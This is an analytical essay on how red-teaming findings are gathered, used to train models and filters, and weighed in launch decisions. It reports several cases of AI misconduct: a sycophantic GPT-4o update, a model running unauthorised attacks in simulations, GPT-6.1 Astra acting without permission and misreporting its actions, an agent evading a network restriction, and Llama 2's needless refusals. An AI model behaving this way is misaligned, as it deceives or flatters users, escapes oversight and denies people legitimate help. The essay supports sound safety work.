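The argument is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues have no measurements of red teamers' skill. The contests support its claim that skill varies widely and a few people matter a great deal, so a company could lose much of its ability to find new failures if a handful of testers left or got out of practice. But they don't show that automation causes such losses. A company could test whether automation weakens skill by giving half its testers an automated assistant for six months, then having everyone attack a new model without one.

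Zhang and colleagues suggest using automation to train new testers on gradually more severe material and to write variations on attacks that experts have designed.

### Dividing the work

Once people have found a failure, software can measure how far it extends. Chouldechova and colleagues consider manual testing critical for discovering new types of attack, and cite Anthropic's view that it can be a first step towards automated, quantitative tests. GPT-Red would suit the measurement stage, since it responds well to a few examples or general advice about strategy.

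In the invented example of the school nurse, the human-data team might have a model write 500 variations of her conversation, with different ages, languages and ways of asking for a diet. An automated judge marks 60 of the replies as failures. A dietitian reads all 60 and confirms 48, then reads 50 of the other 440 at random and finds two failures the judge missed. That suggests the judge missed about 18, which would bring the total to about 66, or 13% of the replies. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number missed could be anywhere from 2 to about 60. The team now has a rough idea of how common the problem is, and the dietitian has read 110 conversations instead of 500. But all 500 came from one person's idea, so the team can't learn much from them about failures unrelated to diets.

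Software can also propose attacks for people to judge. This works well when a reviewer can recognise harm more easily than invent a way to cause it, but the reviewer will only see failures that the software searched for. The search also depends partly on people because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, somebody has to write the software's instructions.

Experts are expensive, so companies tend to want them only for the difficult cases. In the spring 2025 contest, AI systems judged the attacks and experts from government institutes settled appeals. This is efficient, but it mainly corrects wrongful rejections, because contestants have no reason to appeal when the software accepts a bad attack. A company that uses experts this way should also have them check a random sample of the accepted attacks.

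Skilled testers can also use both methods. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards and sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The institute found some of the most serious ones, jailbreaks that worked across many requests, by combining manual and automated attacks. OpenAI doesn't say how much each method contributed, and when a person uses software to develop an idea, there may be no sensible way to separate the two contributions.

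## How findings are used to train models and filters

Finding a failure, by hand or with software, doesn't change the model. Somebody still has to turn the record into training data or a test. One conversation can serve several purposes, but once it has been used for training, it is no longer very useful as a test.

### What a team can make from one conversation

The most direct way to use a finding is to train the model on a corrected answer, which is a form of supervised training. In the invented example of the school nurse's conversation, where a chatbot gave a supposed fifteen-year-old a dangerous meal plan, a dietitian writes the reply the chatbot should have given. The company then trains the chatbot to produce something like it after the same six messages. Good answers take time to write, and the chatbot also picks up the bad habits of the people who write them.

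A preference pair takes less work, because the nurse had already picked the worse of two replies. But if one plan was dangerous and the other only slightly less so, the pair mostly teaches the preference model to tell bad plans apart. The team would probably get more from pairing the nurse's bad reply with the dietitian's good one.

A company can also use the bad reply to train a safety classifier, as an example of what to flag. Meta's Llama Guard is one such classifier. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes it as a small Llama 2 model trained on a list of risks to classify both users' messages and chatbots' replies. Updating this kind of filter is the quickest repair because the company doesn't have to change the chatbot.

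To give the chatbot more than one example to learn from, the team could also have a model write variants of the conversation, like the 500 in the earlier example, and train on those. But if the dietitian had misjudged the original, the variants would repeat her mistake hundreds of times.

Lastly, the team can keep the conversation out of training and use it to test the next version. Of the five uses, only this one shows whether the others worked. A conversation kept for testing can't be put to the other four uses, even as a source of variants, because a chatbot trained on 500 close copies has in effect been trained on the original.

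### How a preference pair changes a score

A preference model gives every reply a score. To train it, the company calculates a loss for each pair, which is a number that shows how badly the scores fit the person's choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of the better reply − score of the worse reply)

The sigmoid of a number x is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Here it is the model's estimate of the chance that a person would pick the better reply.

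Suppose the preference model at first scores the dietitian's reply 0.5 and the meal plan 1.5. The difference is −1, the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If the dietitian's reply then scores 2 and the meal plan 0, the difference is 2, the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13.

Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a reply is acceptable. The strength of each pair's effect on the model is 1 minus the sigmoid. This is 0.73 before training and 0.12 after it, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly has little effect. A mislabelled pair has a large effect once the model has learned the right answer from other pairs. If the team had marked the meal plan as the better reply, that pair would then push the model in the wrong direction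 with a strength of 0.88.

RLHF then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved away from its original behaviour:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the reply now / its probability before training)

The constant β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards text unlike any that people have compared, and the preference model's scores for such text are unreliable.

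The researchers also tried collecting new comparisons as the model changed, retraining the preference model 19 times. On one summarising task, labellers preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one whose preference data came only from the original GPT-2. On the simpler style tasks, collecting new comparisons made no real difference. So for harder tasks, attacks on an older chatbot may be poor training data for a newer one.

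### What Anthropic's attacks did for its models

In Anthropic's 2022 project, Ganguli and colleagues used the results of human attacks to train preference models. The training data were workers' choices between replies from one chatbot, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had only been shown examples of good behaviour. The researchers added comparisons for helpfulness from a separate task, because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help.

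The preference models were then used for RLHF and to choose the least harmful of 16 answers. RLHF takes a lot of computing power during training but little afterwards. Choosing among 16 answers requires no further training of the chatbot, but it takes a lot of computing power for every reply.

The researchers compared the chatbots by the most harmful reply in each conversation, as scored by the preference model. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other types showed no such trend. The models that chose from 16 answers were the hardest to attack overall, although the RLHF model matched them at the largest size. The models that chose from 16 answers were often evasive, which is unsurprising because the least harmful answer will often be the least informative.

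The trend for RLHF is less convincing than it looks because the researchers graded the models with the preference model, which the models had been trained to score well on. They also paired each chatbot with a preference model of its own size, so the two sizes increased together. The attackers' ratings of their own success, which didn't depend on the preference model, showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy enough to hide a modest improvement, so the larger models may still have been safer.

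In earlier tests with fixed prompts, Anthropic had found that showing a model examples of good behaviour made it less toxic. But against live attackers, models given these examples did no better than plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this is because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the human attackers. The RLHF models and those that chose from 16 answers produced harmful replies less often, but they still produced many.

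Anthropic published the attacks so that other researchers could build filters from them. Someone could also use the same data to train a more harmful model, simply by reversing the labels. Ganguli and colleagues decided that the benefit of publishing probably outweighed this risk.

### Redwood's attempt at a filter that never fails

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied a much narrower problem and measured the result more carefully. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The researchers wanted a classifier that would block any new sentence in which a character got hurt. They chose injuries because contractors could recognise them without special training.

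The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction. Contractors from Upwork and Surge AI then attacked it in three rounds:

1. They wrote their own injurious snippets and submitted those that the classifier scored as almost certainly safe.
2. GPT-3 reworded the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

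People labelled everything, and the researchers trained a new classifier after each round. Each time, they removed one ordinary snippet for every attack they had added, so the later classifiers couldn't improve just from having more data.

| Classifier | Snippets added | Share of these that were injurious | Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
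| First version | – | – | 2 | 25.5% |
| After round 1 | 1,492 | 46% | 3 | 27.0% |
| After round 2 | 12,514 | 21% | 2 | 27.8% |
| After round 3 | 4,904 | 62% | 2 | 24.5% |

The main result was that contractors took longer to find a new failure in the last classifier than in the first. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of 31 to 67 minutes. In the main comparison, the researchers assigned contractors to classifiers at random each day and didn't tell them which one they had. Attacks that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that training hadn't introduced many new weaknesses.

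Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is progress, but it falls far short of Redwood's goal. According to the follow-up post *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the original aim was a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with about 37 for the first version.

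The experiment also couldn't show that training on attacks made the filter safer in ordinary use. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test was far too small to tell the classifiers apart. The researchers credit much of the reliability to an extremely strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. This was workable because the story generator could write another sentence until one passed, and readers hardly noticed a drop in quality, but blocking a quarter of harmless questions would make a chatbot impractical.

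The contractors may have made the last classifier look stronger than it was. Particularly against the later versions, they tended to submit borderline injuries, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. Redwood's own researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found much more blatant injuries that the classifier missed. The classifier was small even for 2022, and many of its mistakes were probably failures to understand the story. A larger model might have avoided those, but the researchers expected it would still fail in other ways.

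### Meta's count of violations per hour

Meta used a similar measure on a complete chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) describes several rounds of red teaming, carried out over months by more than 350 employees, contractors and outside specialists. After each round, Meta used some of the conversations to train the chatbot and the preference models, then measured how many successful attacks the average tester could write per hour against the next version.

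For the smallest Llama 2 model, the rate fell from 1.8 failures per hour to 0.45. Meta gives this as an example and doesn't report the figures for the larger models alongside it. It also doesn't say whether the same people tested every version or concentrated on the same risks. Testers who had grown tired or run out of ideas would have made the later versions look safer, while more experienced testers would have made them look less safe.

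Meta's annotators first wrote attacks along with the safe answers the model should have given. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to comparisons because the model's safe answers were often already more detailed than the average annotator's. For each comparison, an annotator wrote an attack and chose the safest of several replies. The newsletter article *Llama 2 follow-up* puts the cost of all Meta's comparisons at about $8 million, though most of them had nothing to do with safety.

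The testers' comments provided useful information that the hourly count didn't. They noticed that early versions produced harmful material without comment, while slightly later ones had learned to start with a refusal's wording, calling the material inappropriate, but then supplied it anyway. Meta says that the latest versions no longer did this.

### What developers have described since

Developers have said less about this stage for newer models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often don't disclose the details of their red teaming. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on its "constitutional classifiers", which Feffer and colleagues cite in their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, mentions thousands of hours of red teaming, but that figure doesn't show how many findings became training data.

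*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in some detail how Meta used red teamers' findings to improve its safety training data and its tests. For example, the red teamers found that the model was more likely to break the rules in less common languages, for which there was little safety training data. This finding is easy to act on because the company knows what data to buy.

In the most detailed recent account, which OpenAI published in July 2026, people play a much smaller role. Wallace and colleagues write that developers commonly train models to resist attacks collected from human red teamers, other models and real users. They object that these collections are small, so a model can quickly learn the attacks in them but remain vulnerable to new ones.

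Their alternative is to train an attacking model and several defending models against each other. In each exercise:

1. The attacker gets a goal, such as making an agent leak a file, and one place where it may insert text.
2. It tries out drafts on the defender and submits its best attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
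4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models.

The attacker tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack when it faced a single defender, so the researchers used many defenders. In a controlled comparison on a smaller model, defenders trained this way became more robust than those that faced an attacker that wasn't learning.

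OpenAI used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to GPT-Red, but one that large is hard to explain without it.

None of the attacks that people wrote for the 2025 Gray Swan contest worked on GPT-5.6. These attacks are more useful as a test than as training data, because people wrote them without knowing what GPT-Red would try. But a new group of contestants could still find attacks that work.

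### Learning the wording, and refusing too much

A model trained on attacks may learn to recognise how they are worded without learning why they are harmful. Suppose a safety classifier's training data includes 500 conversations that mention diets, and 480 are failures like the nurse's. A classifier that flags every mention of a diet would be right about 96% of these conversations. If one in 1,000 real conversations about diets is harmful, the same rule would flag 999 harmless ones for each harmful one.

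Models trained on red teamers' findings can easily learn to refuse harmless requests. Red teamers are paid to produce harmful conversations, so alarming words are far more common in their data than in ordinary use. Llama 2 sometimes refused harmless questions containing words such as "bomb". *Llama 2 follow-up* reports that the model wouldn't explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a program.

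Meta had measured how often the model refused harmless requests before releasing it. Its researchers trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but varied how many of about 100,000 safety examples they added, from none to all. More safety data raised the safety scores and left average helpfulness unchanged, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the requests in Meta's helpfulness tests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, such as one for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

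A commentator in *Llama We Doing This Again?* called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false". It may well be accurate for the requests Meta tested, few of which probably contained alarming words. People who tried the model after its release were looking for silly refusals, and found them. Even a 0.05% rate would mean 500 wrong refusals in every million requests. These would barely lower average helpfulness, but they would mostly affect people with good reasons to ask about subjects such as drugs, weapons or self-harm.

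The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that use the same words, as the team in the invented example did with questions about food. In one method, Meta trained its model on answers the model had written under instructions to be safe and responsible. These answers were sometimes vague and preachy, so Meta kept one only if a safety preference model scored it above the original. OpenAI's reward for finishing the user's task also discourages needless refusals, because a defender that refused everything would get no reward. This reward suits an agent with a clear job better than a conversation about an eating disorder, where finishing the task is much harder to define.

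### Repairs that don't last

Training changes many of a model's parameters at once, so later training on something else can weaken an earlier fix. A company might train a chatbot in March to stop writing harmful meal plans for people with eating disorders, then train it in May to follow users' instructions more closely. If none of the new data mentions eating disorders, the chatbot may start writing the plans again, and nobody will notice unless they repeat the old test.

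For each new version of Llama 2, Meta retried the attacks found in earlier rounds, and on average 90% no longer worked. Meta had also used data from those rounds for training, so the model may have effectively memorised some of the attacks it resisted. The average also doesn't distinguish failures that Meta had never fixed from ones that had come back. A company could tell them apart by recording the result of every attack on every version.

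Mixing safety examples into the main training should help keep other training from undoing safety fixes, since the model is trained on both at once. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on safety and other tasks together. The developer of an open model such as Llama 2 can't prevent the fixes from being undone, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further and remove the refusals.

### Tests that stop being tests

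A test also loses its value if copies of its items get into training. Suppose a company had collected 1,040 attacks built from the crowdworkers' template for insults. If it set aside a random fifth for testing, it would train the model on 832 attacks and test it on 208 nearly identical ones. The model would do very well, and the company would learn only that it had fixed one template. It is safer to set aside all of one tester's work, or a whole subject.

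OpenAI took several precautions of this kind with GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one complete dataset for each type of task and excluded agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software by itself, from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. These scores are much lower than the perfect score on the old human attacks, even allowing for some grading errors.

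A fixed test can also become too easy. Meta reported that the smallest Llama 2 chatbot gave toxic replies to 0% of the prompts in a standard test. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used an automated search that rewarded new kinds of prompts, and found 196 prompts that still drew toxic replies from the same model.

Even a well-kept test becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose twenty versions of a chatbot all fail 5% of the time, and the company tests each on a similar set of 200 conversations. By luck alone, the lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 2.5%. If the company releases that version and reports its score, the failure rate will appear to have halved, even though the chatbot hasn't improved. A second test that nobody looks at until the choice is made would correct this.

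Leakage can also come from the people who judge the test. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce whose labels had trained it. Training rewards the model for pleasing those people, even by exploiting their habits, so a good result shows that it has learned to please them, not that their judgments were right. The labellers who liked the copied sentences in GPT-2's summaries, for example, would probably have kept approving of them in further tests.

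Preference models prolong the problem by reproducing the labellers' habits after the labellers have left. Meta used its safety preference model to measure the effect of adding safety data, much as Anthropic had used its own to grade RLHF models. Meta also had people judge about 2,000 attacks separately. Hiring a second group of labellers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, protects against individual quirks, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the instructions if both groups followed the same ones.

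## How findings affect the decision to release a model

A model usually still has known failures by its launch date, and someone has to decide whether they are bad enough to delay the launch. Developers have published much more about who makes this decision for catastrophic risks than about how a contractor's report reaches the people who make it.

### From a report to a decision

The steps are much like the ones software companies use for bugs. In the invented example, the school nurse reported that a chatbot had given a supposed fifteen-year-old a dangerous meal plan. The company might handle her report like this:

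1. An engineer sends her six messages to the newest version of the chatbot 20 times and gets a dangerous plan seven times.
2. A safety specialist rates the severity, based on how badly the plan could hurt someone, how easily an ordinary user could get it and how many users are likely to ask.
3. A manager makes one person responsible, so that the team training the chatbot and the team running the safety classifier don't each leave the problem to the other.
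4. That person gets the failure repaired, or the company accepts the risk and writes down why.
5. Testers replay the conversation against the repaired version and try new ones that the repair wasn't designed for.
6. The company records the failure, the repair and any remaining risk, and includes them in the system card if they are serious enough.

Severity is probably the hardest of these to judge consistently. A company that multiplies harm by frequency may rank a common insult above rare instructions for making a poison. It makes more sense to sort failures first by the worst harm they could cause, then by how often they occur.

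OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar steps for safety incidents. Staff check whether a report counts as an incident, rate its severity, notify the relevant teams and look for the root cause. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, but the framework doesn't list contractors separately. It also doesn't include OpenAI's severity scale, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would rate the nurse's finding.

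In some of the Chinese organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the people who attacked a model also proposed the repairs. This saves a lot of explaining, but it gives testers some reason to be less rigorous when they retest their own repairs.

OpenAI's most formal procedure covers only a small part of what testers report. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, includes smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. A chatbot that gives dangerous diets to teenagers one at a time probably meets neither definition, even if it eventually harms many of them. Whether findings like the nurse's affect a release therefore depends on a company's ordinary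 launch review.

### Who can stop a launch

For severe risks, OpenAI starts with automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for deeper investigation, including red teaming by human experts or tests by outside organisations. If a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, staff also submit a report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones.

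OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns.

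OpenAI's directors also have a legal reason to put safety first. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. In principle, this stops them from weighing a launch's profits against its risks, though they still depend on management to tell them what the risks are.

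These arrangements may be changing. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

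OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI writes that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

In 2025, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules also left the decision to senior people inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. At Google DeepMind, models that had reached a critical level of capability needed a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. One of the company's corporate governance bodies had to find the safety case adequate before general release.

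None of these rules gives contractors or human-data staff a vote. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. These employees include the human-data managers whose work, according to OpenAI's advert, will inform launch decisions. OpenAI doesn't mention contractors in either provision.

A contractor may have seen fifty conversations and know nothing about the other evidence, which is a good reason not to give contractors a vote on the release. But the person who found a failure can often judge well whether a fix works. A right to retest the model, and to have an objection recorded if it still fails, would probably be more useful than a vote.

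### What finding nothing proves

The people who approve a launch will often see tests in which nobody found a failure. Suppose a model fails in none of 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

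The 0.1% upper limit doesn't hold for these attacks, because they are neither independent nor a random sample of ordinary use. If the testers repeated themselves as much as those in the earlier design-effect example, their 3,000 attacks would be equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and the upper limit would be roughly 0.9%.

That limit would still apply only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. Most users are far less hostile than a red teamer, so the failure rate in ordinary use might be much lower. But users also do things that testers rarely do, such as confiding in a chatbot every evening for months. A failure that appears only in those conversations could be common in the product without ever showing up in the test. No formula can correct for this, because the test contains no information about conversations that nobody tried.

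Malicious users keep trying, so even a very low failure rate may not stop them. For dangerous requests, the time and skill an attacker needs is therefore a more useful measure. OpenAI includes a measure of this kind, attackers' success relative to the resources they use, among the possible ways to check its safeguards.

OpenAI allows for undiscovered dangers when it assesses what a model can do. It treats a one-time test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to use the model. It has also treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. That is the right way to read an inconclusive test, though the company then has to pay for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

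### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company overruling its testers is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The testers were OpenAI's own experienced model designers, not contractors. They talk to each new model before launch, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

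OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some of these testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company launched the update mainly because of these users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

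Users' approval was particularly weak evidence here, because people often like to hear that they are right. Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that they liked it. Relying on users' approval may also have helped cause the sycophancy. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

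OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the update clearly had problems, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

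The case is a good argument for listening to testers, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they dislike half of all updates, their unease is little help in deciding which one to stop. A company could measure how well testers' judgments predict problems by having each tester write down before a launch whether they would release the model, and why, then comparing the answers with what happened. This would also push testers to explain what "slightly off" means while there is still time to investigate.

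### Cases in which OpenAI fixed or withheld a model

Outside testers had more influence on ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The weaknesses they reported didn't stop the launch, but OpenAI made fixes before releasing the product in July 2025. One of the testers was the UK AI Security Institute, which had sent OpenAI the detailed reports described earlier. Such findings are easier to act on than vague concerns because the company can run the same attack before and after a fix.

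Outside organisations can get much better access to models than ordinary contractors. OpenAI writes that groups testing for cybersecurity and biological risks could use models with and without safeguards, and that several other groups could read a model's reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its 2025 framework, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in secure systems and develop attacks on them without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI released Astra that same month, so a model at the Critical level can still be launched if the company considers its safeguards sufficient.

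The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It is unclear how much weight, if any, OpenAI gave this result when it decided to release the model.

Later in September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Its safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that stays within its authority may give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra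 was less likely to give up than earlier models.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that testing can stop a commercially important launch, but not that contractors can. OpenAI and the news reports attribute the findings to internal tests and the safety team. Contractors may have written or labelled some of the test material, as they do for many models, but nobody has said so. In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its standards, so the company may still release it.

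Automated monitoring caused another stop that September. During training on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

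OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for withholding the model but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release something so dangerous. His objection would apply even if OpenAI's testing were excellent, since a later chief executive could make a different choice with the same evidence.

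### Too little time and the wrong version

Testing often comes too late to change much. Ren and colleagues found that red teaming frequently took place after a company had built its product and just before the public release. At that point the company can still add a filter or adjust instructions, but retraining the model or redesigning the product would delay the launch, and a small, junior red team has little power to insist on a delay.

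OpenAI stated in its report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that outside red teamers had access to the original GPT-4o for several months before its 2024 launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its own framework, published the same month, it argued that more frequent releases require tests that scale, with occasional deeper investigations to check them.

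Automation is a less convincing answer for new kinds of failure, which take people time to find. Suppose a certain failure takes testers an average of 20 hours to find, and discoveries come at random. Ten testers with two hours each have a 37% chance of missing it. If each has a full 40-hour week, the chance is practically zero. The chance of a miss in the short test would actually be higher than 37%, since people need some of their two hours to learn how the model behaves.

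The version that people test may also differ from the one the company releases. GPT-4o's outside testers used several snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Early testing gives a company time to fix what testers find, but it can't reveal failures that later training introduces. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were practically identical to those it released, though even small differences can matter. OpenAI thinks its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic partly because several changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful in combination.

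Routine updates may get no red teaming. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described internal and external red teaming as a step for frontier models and risky new products. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year. Repeating the whole process for each update would be expensive, but a company could at least have a few previous testers spend a day with each one.

### Commercial pressure and secrecy

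OpenAI's formal rules allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger is real and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions should prevent the worst outcome, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it doesn't always give in to commercial pressure, but a single decision can't show how often it does.

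Outsiders can rarely check whether a company took a finding seriously. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that results from its red-teaming periods were confidential or needed its approval before publication. It has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It sometimes writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings, which it shows to the evaluator before publication.

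Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report of a working jailbreak would help attackers, at least until the company fixed the weakness, and OpenAI removes details to protect its intellectual property. But the same rules allow a company to leave out a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers of the system card wouldn't know. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to disclose how they test, and that employees who do red teaming may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. They also note that companies use red teaming to reassure the public, a practice some critics dismiss as "security theater".

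A better arrangement would let outside testers publish after a set period, whether or not the company had fixed the failure. Computer security researchers have long used such deadlines. For findings about biological weapons, where a fix may not keep working, testers could report to a government institute and publish only the number and severity of their findings.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, in practice the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The article doesn't require testers to be independent or set a standard for their competence. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

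The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more demanding. Signatories agree to have both qualified evaluation teams and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. These rules concern people who evaluate systemic risks, so they probably don't cover a vendor's contractors testing diet advice.

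OpenAI is vaguer about outsiders in its governance framework, which is also its public summary for the code. It writes only that it "may" ask external experts for input. It does promise not to release a model unless its remaining risks are within acceptable levels, and to document why it considers them acceptable. For models covered by the EU Act, it will also update its report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds.

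California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies accountable. But each company writes much of the standard it has to meet, which weakens that accountability.

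The United States has no equivalent federal duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the riskiest models to share all their red-team safety results with the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect a contractor who reported that a company had launched a model despite a dangerous finding.
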